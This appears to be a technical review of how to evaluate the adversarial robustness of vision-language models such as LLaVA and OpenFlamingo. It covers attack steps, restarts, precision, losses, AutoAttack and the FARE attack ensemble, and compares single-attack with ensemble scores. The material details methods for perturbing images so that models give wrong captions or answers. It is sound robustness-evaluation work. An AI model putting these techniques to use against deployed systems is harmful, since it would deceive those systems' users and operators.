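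Ten steps were already too few for image classifiers. Pintor and colleagues mention two defences whose developers tested them with 7 and 10 steps of PGD, in evaluations that later turned out to be flawed. Ten steps are also a problem for the robust encoders, because Schlarmann and colleagues trained both FARE and their versions of TeCoA on images from 10-step PGD. A 10-step test therefore searches about as hard as the training attack, although with a different loss. A later revision of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through the checklist of Carlini and colleagues, which advises against testing only with the attacks used in training and against relying on the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. On OpenFlamingo, a single step left a CIDEr score of 73.88.

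The loss curve can show that a run was too short without a second run, but the sign in the table above is not always reliable. In a 10-step run, the last 10 steps are the whole run, so any progress counts as a sign that the run was too short, which seems right. With APGD, the sign can miss a run that was too short. APGD may halve its step size at each of its eight checkpoints and finish with steps 1/256 of their initial size, and steps that small hardly change the loss wherever the search is. A flat curve at the end of an APGD run may therefore be due more to the small steps than to reaching a maximum, and only a new, longer run can settle which it is.

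### What long attacks cost

A 10,000-step attack on LLaVA in single precision takes about two hours per image on an A100, or roughly 0.7 seconds per step. For 500 images, 10 steps take about an hour, 100 steps take ten hours, and 10,000 steps take 1,000 hours, which is six weeks on one GPU. The targeted tests by Schlarmann and colleagues use six texts with 25 images each, which takes 300 hours for each encoder and radius. Attacking several images at once may reduce this, but 10,000 steps is still too slow for a full test set on every model in a comparison. Even the 2023 attack took Schlarmann and colleagues an average of 5 hours and 8 minutes for 200 images on OpenFlamingo.

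This is why most checks have to run on a subset. Pintor and colleagues suggest repeating the attack only on the images where a test found a problem. In question answering, an image whose score is already zero needs no further attack. If too many images remain, the evaluator can draw 50 of them at random, attack those for ten times as long, and report how far their average score fell. A large fall means that the score on the full set is too high, even if the evaluator lacks the resources to correct it.

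### Restarts and step size

A restart runs the same attack again from another random point within the radius, and the evaluator keeps the lower score for each image. If a single run breaks a particular image with probability p, then r independent runs break it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^r

If each run has a probability p = 0.2 of breaking an image, the chance that at least one of five independent runs breaks it is 67%. An image that survives one run may therefore be quite easy to break. The attack fails this check if there is a large gap between the average score of a single run and the average of each image's lowest score over five runs. If the gap is negligible, an unlucky starting point isn't limiting the attack, but all five runs may still share a weakness, such as a poor loss.

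Restarting the attack helped little against the small classifiers that Mądry and colleagues studied, where runs from many starting points reached similar losses. This may not carry over to a model with billions of parameters and a loss defined on text. Five runs of 100 steps take as much compute as one run of 500, so it is worth trying both on a subset of the data. The model should generate its text without random sampling during this check, because otherwise the lowest of five scores may reflect an unlucky caption rather than a better perturbation.

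If the step size is fixed, arithmetic can show that the steps are too small. Ten steps of 0.25/255 move a pixel value by at most 2.5/255, so an attack with a radius of 4/255 never reaches its limit. In less obvious cases, the evaluator runs the attack with half and with twice the step size, and a clearly lower score from either means the original size was wrong. APGD needs this check too, since Schlarmann and Hein got a stronger attack on OpenFlamingo just by halving its initial step.

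### Higher precision

Schlarmann and colleagues write that single precision makes the attack stronger than half precision but takes more compute. Half precision may weaken the attack in two ways. First, small gradients can become zero. The smallest positive number in the common 16-bit format is about 0.00000006, and anything below half of that is rounded to zero. The program computes a pixel's gradient by multiplying many small numbers as it works back from the loss through the language model and the encoder, so the result can fall below this limit. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD leaves such a pixel where it is, while in single precision the pixel would take a full step. Second, rounding can flip the sign of a small gradient, which is worse because the pixel then moves the wrong way.

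A standard remedy is to multiply the loss by a constant such as 1,024 before computing the gradient. This keeps small values from becoming zero without changing any signs, as long as the large values don't exceed the format's maximum of 65,504. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, has nearly the same range as single precision, so gradients rarely become zero, but it rounds more coarsely.

Coarse rounding also affects the image. If the program scales pixel values to between 0 and 1, neighbouring numbers in the upper half of that range are about an eighth of a pixel unit (1/255) apart in the common 16-bit format, and almost exactly one unit apart in bfloat16. At a radius of 1/255, a bright pixel stored in bfloat16 can take only about three values, and any step smaller than half a unit has no effect. The program should keep the image and the perturbation in single precision and convert only the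 copy that goes into the model. Small steps then add up even when each one is too small to change the model's input.

Before a full single-precision run, the evaluator can quickly estimate how much half precision affects the attack by computing the gradient for about 20 images in both formats and counting how many pixel values have the same gradient sign in each. If nearly all agree, precision probably matters little. If many are zero or reversed in half precision, the score should come from a single-precision run. The evaluator should also generate the final text in the format people will use to run the model, because a perturbation that only just succeeds in changing a word in one format may not change it in the other.

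### Another loss

The usual loss, the negative log-likelihood of the attack label, can produce a gradient of zero when the model is very confident. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the label token's logit is the token's probability minus one. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.99999999, the gradient is about −0.00000001, which rounds to zero in half precision, so the attack gets no gradient from the token it most needs to change.

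An alternative is the margin between logits, which Pintor and colleagues list among the typical attack losses. For a label token y with logit f_y, it is

m = f_y − max over k ≠ y of f_k

The attack lowers the margin m, which is the label's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. Once m is below zero, the model prefers another token. The gradient of m is 1 with respect to the label's logit and −1 with respect to the highest other logit, however confident the model is. For a caption, the evaluator can average the margins over the label's tokens. Schlarmann and colleagues did something similar when they attacked the encoders as plain classifiers, running APGD once with the standard loss and once with a rescaled margin.

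If the second loss gives a much lower score, the first one was weakening the attack. Agreement between the two is only weak evidence that the attack is strong. Malik and colleagues compared APGD with two versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack on their most robust model at 8/255 and found consistent results, but their averages include the clean scores, which makes any difference look smaller. The same model's average captioning score was 65.3 under single APGD and 43.5 under an ensemble, so a much stronger attack was possible.

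### A larger radius

The worst-case score cannot rise with the radius, so if the measured score rises between two runs on the same images, the attack at the larger radius failed to find the worst case. In Malik and colleagues' results, for example, LLaVA with plain CLIP scored 6.2 on TextVQA under their single APGD attack at 4/255 and 6.52 at 8/255. The perturbed images from the 4/255 run were also allowed at 8/255 and would have given the lower score, so the attack at 8/255 was not at full strength.

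The violation of 0.32 points is small, equivalent to fewer than two fully correct answers out of 500. If the two runs had used different random samples, chance could easily explain it. It is more telling that the score hardly moved when the radius doubled. A stronger attack could have lowered the score much further at 8/255, where the ensemble reduced it to zero.

Averages hide most violations, because the few images with higher scores at the larger radius are outweighed by the many with lower ones. It is better to compare the scores image by image and count how many rose. If 60 of 500 answers are wrong under attack at 4/255 but right at 8/255, the search at 8/255 failed on at least 12% of the images, even if the average fell by ten points. To fix this, the evaluator can start the run at the larger radius from the perturbation found at the smaller one and keep whichever of the two images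 gives the lower score, so that the score cannot rise. But a failed search then no longer shows up as a higher score, so the count should come from independent runs.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting success rates over a range of radii, and the largest radii help show whether the attack is strong enough. With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker can replace the photograph with any other picture, so the CIDEr score should fall to about 3, the level of shuffled captions. A score that levels off well above that shows that the attack is too weak, as happened with LLaVA-1.5-13B at 128/255. For question answering, an unlimited attack that leaves accuracy at 30% or 40% is surely too weak, since 4/255 was enough to reduce the accuracy of LLaVA with plain CLIP to zero on VQAv2.

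### An undefended model that should collapse

Before trusting the result on a defended model, the evaluator should run exactly the same attack on the version with the plain CLIP encoder. Other researchers have already broken that model at these radii, so an attack that leaves it with a good score must be weak. Schlarmann and colleagues required their sequence of attacks to break the original models completely while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

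Hossain and Imteaj's results show why this check is useful. Their 1,000-step attack at 4/255 succeeded on only 11 of 20 attempts against plain CLIP, while Schlarmann and colleagues succeeded every time against the same model at that radius with half as many steps. The target texts differed, and perhaps other settings did too, so a reader can't judge an attack's strength from the number of steps alone. But an attack that breaks an undefended model only 55% of the time is clearly not at full strength, so its 0% success rate against TeCoA⁴ couldn't be trusted. With 20,000 steps, the attack broke plain CLIP every time and TeCoA⁴ three times.

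An attack can pass the check and still be too weak, because a defended model can need a much stronger attack than an undefended one. Schlarmann and colleagues called TeCoA⁴ completely robust to their targeted attacks at 4/255 because the attacks never succeeded, even with 10,000 steps. Hossain and Imteaj then succeeded with twice as many steps and different target texts. Pintor and colleagues give the same warning about all six of their tests, comparing them to software tests, which a program may pass while still containing bugs nobody has looked for.

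Malik and colleagues' single attack fails this check. It left plain CLIP with a CIDEr score of 12.86 on COCO, still well above the level of shuffled captions. On VQAv2, it left an accuracy of 26.34% even at 8/255, where their ensemble reached zero. An attack that falls this far short on an undefended model probably falls at least as far short on FARE⁴, so FARE⁴'s worst-case score on COCO is likely to be far below 67.22.

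## Running several attacks and keeping the worst result

An evaluator can also tighten the bound by running several attacks on each image and keeping the lowest score. The best-known test of this kind is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built for image classifiers. Schlarmann and colleagues followed the same principle when they tested FARE, but they had to choose different attacks because the outputs were captions and answers.

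### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein thought many evaluations were poor partly because most papers relied on PGD or weaker attacks. They combined four attacks that search in different ways and have fixed settings, so nobody has to tune them for a new defence.

| Attack | How it searches | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy loss | Follows the gradient towards any wrong class within the radius | 100 steps |
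| APGD with targeted DLR loss | Follows the gradient towards one chosen wrong class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Targeted FAB | Uses gradients to find the smallest perturbation that changes the decision | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Square Attack | Makes random changes and keeps those that help, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

An image counts as broken if at least one of the four finds a perturbation within the radius that changes the classification.

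The first two attacks differ mainly in their loss. Cross-entropy is the negative log-likelihood of the correct class, so it has the same trouble with very confident models as the caption loss. The margin between logits avoids this, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) removes the scale by dividing the margin by the distance between the highest and third-highest logits:

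DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 9 and the next two highest logits are 7 and 4, the loss is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.4, but the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero in floating-point arithmetic. The targeted version replaces the highest other logit with the logit of the chosen class and adjusts the divisor.

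Results for five defences on CIFAR-10, at a radius of about 8/255, show why relying on a single loss or search method is risky. The figures are percentages of images the model still classifies correctly.

| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Developers' own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
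| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |

APGD with cross-entropy did almost nothing against the defence by Pang and colleagues, while the same optimiser with the DLR loss broke every image. FAB didn't break any additional images against the defence by Xiao and colleagues, where the random search worked best. In the last row, no attack alone got below 29.10%, but together they reached 26.93%, because some images that resisted one attack fell to another.

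AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of 49 models without random components, and for 13 of them the difference was more than ten percentage points. For the remaining model, the developers had run a variant of PGD for 200 steps with 180 restarts and found an accuracy of 52.81%, compared with 52.84% for AutoAttack. So one kind of attack can match an ensemble if it suits the model and is run with enough steps and restarts. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it finds the worst case.

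### Why the classification losses do not fit generated text

When Schlarmann and colleagues tested their encoders as plain classifiers, they could use the first two attacks of AutoAttack unchanged, except on a dataset with two classes, where they left out the DLR loss because it needs a third logit. Captions and free answers are harder to handle, but they have enough classes for the DLR loss. A language model has a logit for each of tens of thousands of tokens, so an evaluator could easily compute the loss at every position in the attack label and average the values.

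For a caption model, a high loss would not mean a wrong output. A classifier is wrong whenever an incorrect class has the highest logit. A caption model that replaces "bike" with "bicycle" has also changed its top choice, but the caption is still correct. The targeted attacks in AutoAttack aim at the nine other classes with the highest logits, which are all wrong by definition, whereas the highest-scoring alternatives to a word in a caption are often its synonyms.

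A caption is also a sequence, and the loss for each token is computed as if the model had already written the label's earlier tokens. Suppose the label is "a dog on a sofa" and the attack makes the model start with "two" instead of "a". The loss at the second position still depends on the probability of "dog" after "a", which has little to do with what the model will write after "two".

FAB has a similar difficulty because it searches for the nearest boundary between two classes. CIDEr gives captions a graded score, so there is no single boundary between right and wrong. The smallest perturbation that changes a caption may also change only one unimportant word. Square Attack would be the easiest to adapt because it needs only the value of a loss.

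Compute time is another obstacle. The three gradient-based attacks take 1,900 steps on an image if they all fail. A single-precision attack on LLaVA takes about 0.7 seconds per step, so the three would take about 22 minutes per image, or nearly eight days for 500 such images. Square Attack would add 5,000 queries per image.

### The FARE pipeline

Schlarmann and colleagues kept APGD and the negative log-likelihood but varied the label, and they saved the expensive arithmetic for the images that needed it. For captioning, their procedure works as follows:

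1. Take one of the five reference captions as the attack label and run APGD in half precision for 100 steps on every image still under attack.
2. Generate a caption from each altered image and compute its CIDEr score. For each image, store the lowest score so far, along with the perturbation and the label that produced it.
3. Stop attacking images whose score is below 10 on COCO or below 2 on Flickr30k.
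4. Repeat these steps with the other four reference captions.
5. Attack the remaining images again in single precision, using the stored label and starting from the stored perturbation.
6. Average the lowest scores over all the images, including those that dropped out early.

The initial step size is ε, as in the 2023 attack. The two thresholds are about 9% and 3% of LLaVA's clean scores with plain CLIP, so an image that drops out already has a caption that shares almost nothing with the human ones. CIDEr's rarity weights have to come from a fixed set of captions so that scores from different rounds are comparable.

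Starting the last attack from the best perturbation builds on the half-precision work. The new image may still have a higher CIDEr score than the stored one, so the evaluator has to compare the two scores and keep the lower.

For question answering, the labels are the five most frequent of the ten human answers. The threshold is zero, so the pipeline keeps attacking an image as long as the model's answer earns any credit. It then adds two targeted attacks in single precision, one to make the model answer "Maybe" and the other to make it answer "Word". On TextVQA, Schlarmann and colleagues found the "Word" attack unnecessary and used only "Maybe".

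Early stopping reduces the compute the ensemble needs. If the attack succeeds with the first label, an image takes 100 half-precision steps, and only the remaining images go through the full set of attacks. On OpenFlamingo, the whole ensemble took an average of 40 minutes for 200 images, compared with just over five hours for the single attack from 2023. Early stopping helps less for a model with a robust encoder than for one with plain CLIP because the early attacks succeed on fewer of its images.

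Some later descriptions of the method are shorter. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) describes the second stage as 100 single-precision steps on images whose CIDEr score is still above a threshold or, for questions, on those that the first stage did not successfully attack. Anyone reproducing such an evaluation needs to know what "successfully" means. If an answer's accuracy falls from 1 to 0.3, the attack has changed the answer, but under a threshold of zero the image would stay in the run. Counting the attack as successful and stopping there would leave 0.3 in the average, even if an attack using another label could have reduced it to zero.

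### Why one label is not enough

An attack on one reference caption doesn't steer the model away from the others. Suppose people described a photograph as "a man riding a wave on a surfboard" and "a surfer in the ocean". An attack that makes the first caption extremely improbable may just move the model to the second. The loss is high, but the new caption is correct and scores well. An attack on the second caption might do better, or it might leave the model's original caption unchanged. The evaluator can't know in advance which caption will work for which image, so the pipeline runs an attack on each.

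The alternative is to attack all five captions at once by maximising the sum of their losses. This takes one run instead of five, but the negative log-likelihood has no upper limit, so the optimiser can increase the sum by making one caption ever less probable while another stays likely.

In question answering, attacking several labels separately may still fail to produce a wrong answer. In the earlier question about the colour of a cat, people answered "white", "tan", "off-white" or "grey". An attack on "white" might make the model answer "tan", which scores 0.6. A separate attack on "tan" might leave the model's original answer, "white", unchanged, because it only tries to make "tan" less likely. If the attacks on the other two labels also leave the answer as "white", the lowest score is 0.6, although a perturbation that gives a wrong answer may well exist.

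A targeted attack avoids this problem because it gives the optimiser a specific wrong answer to aim for. None of the ten annotators wrote "Maybe", so the model scores zero if it gives that answer. "Maybe" also works well as a target for yes/no questions, because pushing the model away from "yes" usually produces "no", which some annotators may have given. Both "Maybe" and "Word" are short, which makes them easier to produce than a whole sentence.

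Croce and Hein found a similar advantage for classifiers. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version of APGD with the DLR loss beat the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons. However, they targeted the most likely wrong classes for each image, while the FARE pipeline uses the same two words for every image. For a stronger test, an evaluator could also target the wrong answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, after checking that no annotator gave it.

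### A worked example

The table shows invented CIDEr scores for four images after each of three attacks, one for each reference caption.

| Image | First label | Second label | Third label | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| B | 80 | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 9 | 9 |
| D | 8 | 50 | 60 | 8 |
| Average | 38.25 | 41.5 | 29.75 | 7 |

An evaluator who ran only the first attack would report a score of 38.25. Running all three and reporting the lowest average would give 29.75, still more than four times the 7 that comes from taking the lowest score for each image. The difference is so large because each attack fails on some images that another attack breaks.

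With a threshold of 10, the evaluator needs only seven of the 12 attack runs. The first label takes four runs, after which images A and D drop out with scores of 5 and 8. The second label takes two runs, on B and C, and B drops out with a score of 6. The third label takes one run, on C. Starting with the third label would take eight runs in total, since only C would drop out after the first round.

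Early stopping doesn't change the average in this example, but it can in others. If another attack could have lowered image A's score from 5 to 0, early stopping would miss this. The error is at most the total score of the images that dropped out, divided by the number of all images. For example, if 60% of the images drop out with an average score of 5, a full run could lower the overall average by at most 3 points. For questions with a threshold of zero, early stopping causes no error because accuracy cannot fall any further.

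### One optimiser throughout

The FARE pipeline varies the labels, the precision and the targets, but every attack in it is APGD and needs the gradient of the same kind of loss through the whole model. A fault that makes this gradient useless will affect all of them. The ensemble is therefore less diverse than AutoAttack, which includes one attack that searches for the smallest perturbation and another that uses no gradients.

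How much attack diversity matters depends on the defence. Square Attack lowered the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' classifier far more than either APGD attack did, and running APGD with more labels or higher precision might never have closed that gap. For Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier, APGD with cross-entropy alone did nearly as well as all four attacks together. FARE and TeCoA also come from adversarial training, so the pipeline's lack of diversity probably matters less for them than for a defence that disrupts gradients. But this is an inference from small image classifiers, and it doesn't replace running a different attack on the vision-language model itself.

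In question answering, the targeted attacks provide some of the missing variety. When the model is almost certain of "yes", the loss for that label has almost no gradient, but the loss for the improbable target "Maybe" has a strong one. The last stage therefore largely avoids the problem of overconfident answers. Captioning has no targeted attack, so it lacks this safeguard. An evaluator could add one that aims at a short, unrelated caption, or use the margin between logits as the loss on the images that survive.

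### Evaluations that mix algorithms

Several papers from 2026 use more than one attack algorithm on captioning or question answering, for different purposes. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field's evaluation protocols as still fragmented, especially for models that process audio or video.

*PDA* uses one of the broader selections of attacks. Besides PGD, it includes an adaptive attack that accounts for the defence's random paraphrasing, and attacks that don't need the model's weights, including AttackVLM and AnyAttack. The tests cover VQAv2 and COCO, but the captioning metric is a CLIP-based similarity, so the captioning results can't be compared with the CIDEr scores from the FARE pipeline.

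*VALD* (2026) proposes a method for detecting altered images and evaluates it on captioning with three attacks, MF-ii, MixAttack and M-Attack. MF-ii and MixAttack subtly change the image to interfere with the model's perception of it. M-Attack includes random cropping in its search so that the perturbation survives common defences. The models tested include LLaVA and the more recent Qwen3-VL. *VALD* runs each attack with its standard settings, so the results are comparable with those in the papers that introduced the attacks.

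*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) compares a new attack with seven others to rank them, not to test a defence. It uses 1,000 images each from Flickr30k and TextVQA, among other data, and runs the new attack with PGD for 100 steps at a radius of 8/255. This comparison shows which attack is strongest on average, but as in the worked example, a model can score much higher against that attack alone than against all of them together.

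Readers can't calculate an ensemble's combined score from a table that gives only one average per attack. In the invented example, the three averages are consistent with any combined score from 0 to 29.75. Authors can solve this by publishing the scores for individual images, which take up very little space.

The attacks must also use the same images, prompt and metric, and no perturbation may exceed the radius reported with the score. If one attack ran at 8/255 and another at 4/255, their combined result is a bound for 8/255 only. The attacks can assume different levels of knowledge about the model, because an attacker with the weights can use any perturbation that a less informed attacker would find. All the results therefore count towards the worst case for a white-box attacker.

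An evaluator who has run the FARE pipeline can add a different algorithm with moderate extra compute by trying it on a random sample of the images that the pipeline failed to break. If the new attack breaks none of 50 sampled images, it would probably break fewer than 6% of all the surviving images. If it breaks ten, the ensemble has missed perturbations on roughly a fifth of the surviving images, and the new attack should run on all of them.

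## How far single-attack and ensemble results differ

Schlarmann and colleagues ran both a single attack and an ensemble of attacks on OpenFlamingo, and Malik and colleagues did the same on LLaVA. In both papers, models with robust encoders scored much lower under the ensemble than under the single attack. The gap varied with the encoder, the task and the radius, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct a single-attack score.

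### OpenFlamingo with CLIP and FARE⁴

Schlarmann and colleagues compared the FARE pipeline with the single attack from 2023 on OpenFlamingo-9B, using 200 samples each from COCO and VQAv2.

| Encoder | Attack | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Single | 5.7 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| CLIP | Ensemble | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| FARE⁴ | Single | 67.9 | 55.6 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
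| FARE⁴ | Ensemble | 30.4 | 21.7 | 26.3 | 21.4 |

With FARE⁴, OpenFlamingo scores 74.1 on clean COCO images. The single attack at 4/255 left 55.6, so an evaluator who ran only that attack would have concluded that the model keeps three quarters of its captioning score. The ensemble left 21.7, less than a third. The gap is wider at 2/255, where the single attack lowered the score by about 6 points and the ensemble by about 44, roughly seven times as much. These comparisons are approximate because the clean score comes from all available images, not just the 200 attacked ones.

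The score was also lower under the ensemble at 2/255 (30.4) than under the single attack at 4/255 (55.6). The worst-case score cannot rise with the radius, so at 4/255 it is at most 30.4, and the single attack overestimated it by at least 25 points.

On VQAv2 the gap for FARE⁴ was smaller, at 11.7 points for the lower radius and 8.4 for the higher one, partly because accuracy could fall less from its clean value of 46.1%. The gap was also proportionally smaller. At 4/255, the ensemble's score was 28% below the single attack's for questions, compared with 61% below for captions.

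The single attack and the ensemble give nearly the same result for plain CLIP. At 4/255, the single attack reduced CLIP's COCO score to 2.9, about what shuffled captions score. It therefore passes the check of breaking an undefended model, but it overstated FARE⁴'s score by at least 34 points.

Across all eight combinations of encoder, dataset and radius, the single attack took an average of 5 hours and 8 minutes, and the ensemble took 40 minutes. Early stopping must have made the ensemble faster on plain CLIP than on FARE⁴. But even if its four runs on plain CLIP had taken no time, its four runs on FARE⁴ would have averaged only 80 minutes, about a quarter of the single attack's average.

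The paper's main evaluation ran the ensemble on 500 images per dataset. The ensemble reduced FARE⁴'s scores at 4/255 to 22.8 on COCO and 21.0 on VQAv2, close to the results on 200 images, which suggests that the small sample was fairly typical. For plain CLIP on VQAv2, however, the score fell to 0.0 in the main evaluation but only to 4.1 in the comparison on 200 images. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because an average of 4.1 means that at least nine of the 200 answers still earned some credit, while none of the 500 did in the main evaluation. The comparison probably used a weaker version of the ensemble, perhaps one without the targeted attacks. If so, the true gap on VQAv2 is somewhat larger than the table shows.

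### LLaVA with seven encoders

Malik and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-7B and 500 images from each of six datasets. They report results for both their 100-step single attack and an ensemble similar to the FARE pipeline at 8/255.

Besides CLIP and FARE⁴, the comparison includes Sim-CLIP⁴, another version of CLIP trained on adversarial images while keeping its vectors close to the original ones. ViT-B/16 is a smaller encoder trained on adversarial images from ImageNet alone. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G went through much larger-scale training, first on adversarial versions of image–text pairs from the web and then on ImageNet. AdvXLCLIP-L went through only the web stage. The captioning columns below average CIDEr over COCO and Flickr30k, and the question columns average accuracy over VQAv2, TextVQA, VizWiz and OK-VQA.

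| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, single | Captions, ensemble | Questions, clean | Questions, single | Questions, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.34 | 5.06 | 1.09 | 54.55 | 12.48 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 54.33 | 20.32 | 7.26 | 36.60 | 19.08 | 10.12 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 85.63 | 30.26 | 11.18 | 46.37 | 21.77 | 13.12 |
| FARE⁴ | 87.56 | 38.98 | 13.03 | 48.54 | 25.92 | 14.19 |
| AdvXL-H | 82.89 | 54.72 | 32.93 | 44.58 | 25.76 | 21.28 |
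| AdvXL-G | 85.71 | 56.25 | 34.39 | 45.81 | 27.57 | 22.40 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.10 | 64.10 | 41.57 | 51.86 | 32.53 | 25.92 |

Captioning scores under the ensemble are two thirds lower than under the single attack for FARE⁴ and about a third lower for AdvXLCLIP-L. Question-answering accuracy falls by 45% for FARE⁴ and 17% for AdvXL-H, and to zero for plain CLIP. Most of the accuracy plain CLIP kept under the single attack came from VQAv2, where it scored 26.34%. Halving every single-attack captioning score would overestimate FARE⁴'s score under the ensemble and underestimate those of all three AdvXL encoders.

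Comparing results across papers shows how the gap changes with the radius. *Robust-LLaVA* reports ensemble scores for two models that Malik and colleagues apparently also tested with the single attack, since the clean scores match to two decimal places. The models are versions of LLaVA with AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H. Their language model was fully retrained, which is why their scores differ a little from those above. The table gives their CIDEr scores on COCO.

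| Encoder | Attack | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvXL-G | Single | 110.40 | 102.40 | 93.21 | 75.58 |
| AdvXL-G | Ensemble | 110.40 | 89.68 | 76.59 | 47.12 |
| AdvXL-H | Single | 108.43 | 103.10 | 93.84 | 72.69 |
| AdvXL-H | Ensemble | 108.43 | 88.73 | 73.60 | 43.88 |

The gap between the single attack and the ensemble roughly doubles, from 13 or 14 points at 2/255 to more than 28 at 8/255. Even so, the single attack is less accurate at the smaller radius. At 2/255, it did 39% as much damage as the ensemble to AdvXL-G and 27% as much to AdvXL-H, compared with about 55% for both at 8/255. The gap is smaller at 2/255 only because neither attack did much damage there.

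### Rankings that held and rankings that changed

On captions, the seven encoders ranked in the same order under both attacks, so the single attack was enough to identify the most robust one. The three AdvXL encoders were at least 15 points ahead of FARE⁴ under the single attack and almost 20 points ahead under the ensemble.

On question answering, only one pair of encoders changed order. FARE⁴ was 0.16 points ahead of AdvXL-H under the single attack but 7.09 points behind it under the ensemble. With four datasets of 500 images each, the standard error of a difference between two such averages is about 1.4 points, so only the ensemble showed a clear difference between the two encoders.

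| Dataset | FARE⁴, single | AdvXL-H, single | FARE⁴, ensemble | AdvXL-H, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 35.72 | 35.30 | 19.12 | 30.32 |
| OK-VQA | 22.92 | 29.56 | 8.08 | 23.04 |
| TextVQA | 11.14 | 10.30 | 5.66 | 8.12 |
| VizWiz | 33.89 | 27.89 | 23.91 | 23.65 |

Under the single attack, FARE⁴ led on three of the four datasets, and its 6-point lead on VizWiz offset its deficit on OK-VQA. Under the ensemble, its VizWiz lead nearly disappeared and AdvXL-H was ahead on the other three datasets. A paper that tested only VQAv2 with the single attack would have called the two encoders equally robust, although they were 11 points apart under the ensemble.

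When models have close scores on captioning, their ranking can also change with the attack. Among the retrained models on COCO at 4/255, AdvXL-H was 0.63 points ahead of AdvXL-G under the single attack and 2.99 points behind it under the ensemble. Differences that small may be due to chance, so neither attack reliably ranks the two models.

A ranking from a single attack is more trustworthy when the differences are large and the encoders were trained similarly. The attack probably overstates the robustness of similarly trained encoders to a similar degree. For example, FARE⁴ and Sim-CLIP⁴ both keep their vectors close to CLIP's, and on question answering the ensemble lowered their single-attack scores by 45% and 40%. For FARE⁴ and AdvXL-H, which were trained very differently, the reductions were 45% and 17%.

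### The measured benefit of a defence

A single attack can overestimate a model's robustness but can't underestimate it. The difference between two models' scores can be wrong in either direction, because each score is an upper bound and the two may be too high by different amounts.

In the OpenFlamingo comparison, the single attack overstated the benefit of the defence. On COCO at 4/255, FARE⁴ scored 52.7 points more than plain CLIP under the single attack but only 20.6 points more under the ensemble. On VQAv2 with LLaVA at 8/255, the single attack understated the benefit. FARE⁴ led plain CLIP by 9.4 points under the single attack and by 19.1 under the ensemble, because the single attack overestimated both scores but overestimated plain CLIP's by more.

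The same thing happened when Malik and colleagues tested adversarial training. During instruction tuning of LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L, they trained the language model and the layer connecting it to the encoder on perturbed images, but left the encoder unchanged. At 8/255, this raised average question accuracy by 1.5 points under the single attack and 4.3 under the ensemble. The smaller gain is about one standard error, so it could easily be noise, while the larger gain is about three.

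At 4/255, the single attack would have led to the wrong decision. The table gives the change in score due to this training.

| Test | Single attack | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, 4/255 | +0.2 | +4.0 |
| COCO, 8/255 | +3.2 | +3.0 |
| VQAv2, 4/255 | −0.3 | +3.2 |
| VQAv2, 8/255 | +1.3 | +5.2 |

The training lowered the clean captioning score by about 4 points and clean question accuracy by about 2.5 points. An evaluator with only the single-attack results at 4/255 would have seen these losses but no benefit, and dropped the method.

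The authors write that the gains from this training grow with the strength of the attack. This is well supported for questions, where the gain at 8/255 was larger under the ensemble on all four datasets. The evidence for captions is weak. The average gain rose from 1.2 points under the single attack to 1.9 under the ensemble, but the rise comes entirely from Flickr30k, where the change went from −0.7 to +0.8. On COCO the gain fell slightly.

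The single attack can also understate the harm from a training choice. Training the encoder along with the rest of the model, instead of leaving it unchanged, lowered the average captioning score at 8/255 by 6.0 points under the single attack and by 8.3 under the ensemble. Both results favor leaving the encoder unchanged.

### What can explain the gap

Every attack in these two ensembles is APGD, so attack diversity is a poor explanation for their lower scores. The ensembles differ from the single attacks in several other ways at once.

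| | OpenFlamingo, single | OpenFlamingo, ensemble | LLaVA, single | LLaVA, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | APGD | APGD | APGD | APGD |
| Labels per image | One | Up to five | One | Several |
| Precision | Single | Half, then single | Half | Half, then single |
| Runs per image | One | Up to six for captions, eight for questions | One | Several |
| Which result counts | The only one | The lowest score | The only one | The lowest score |

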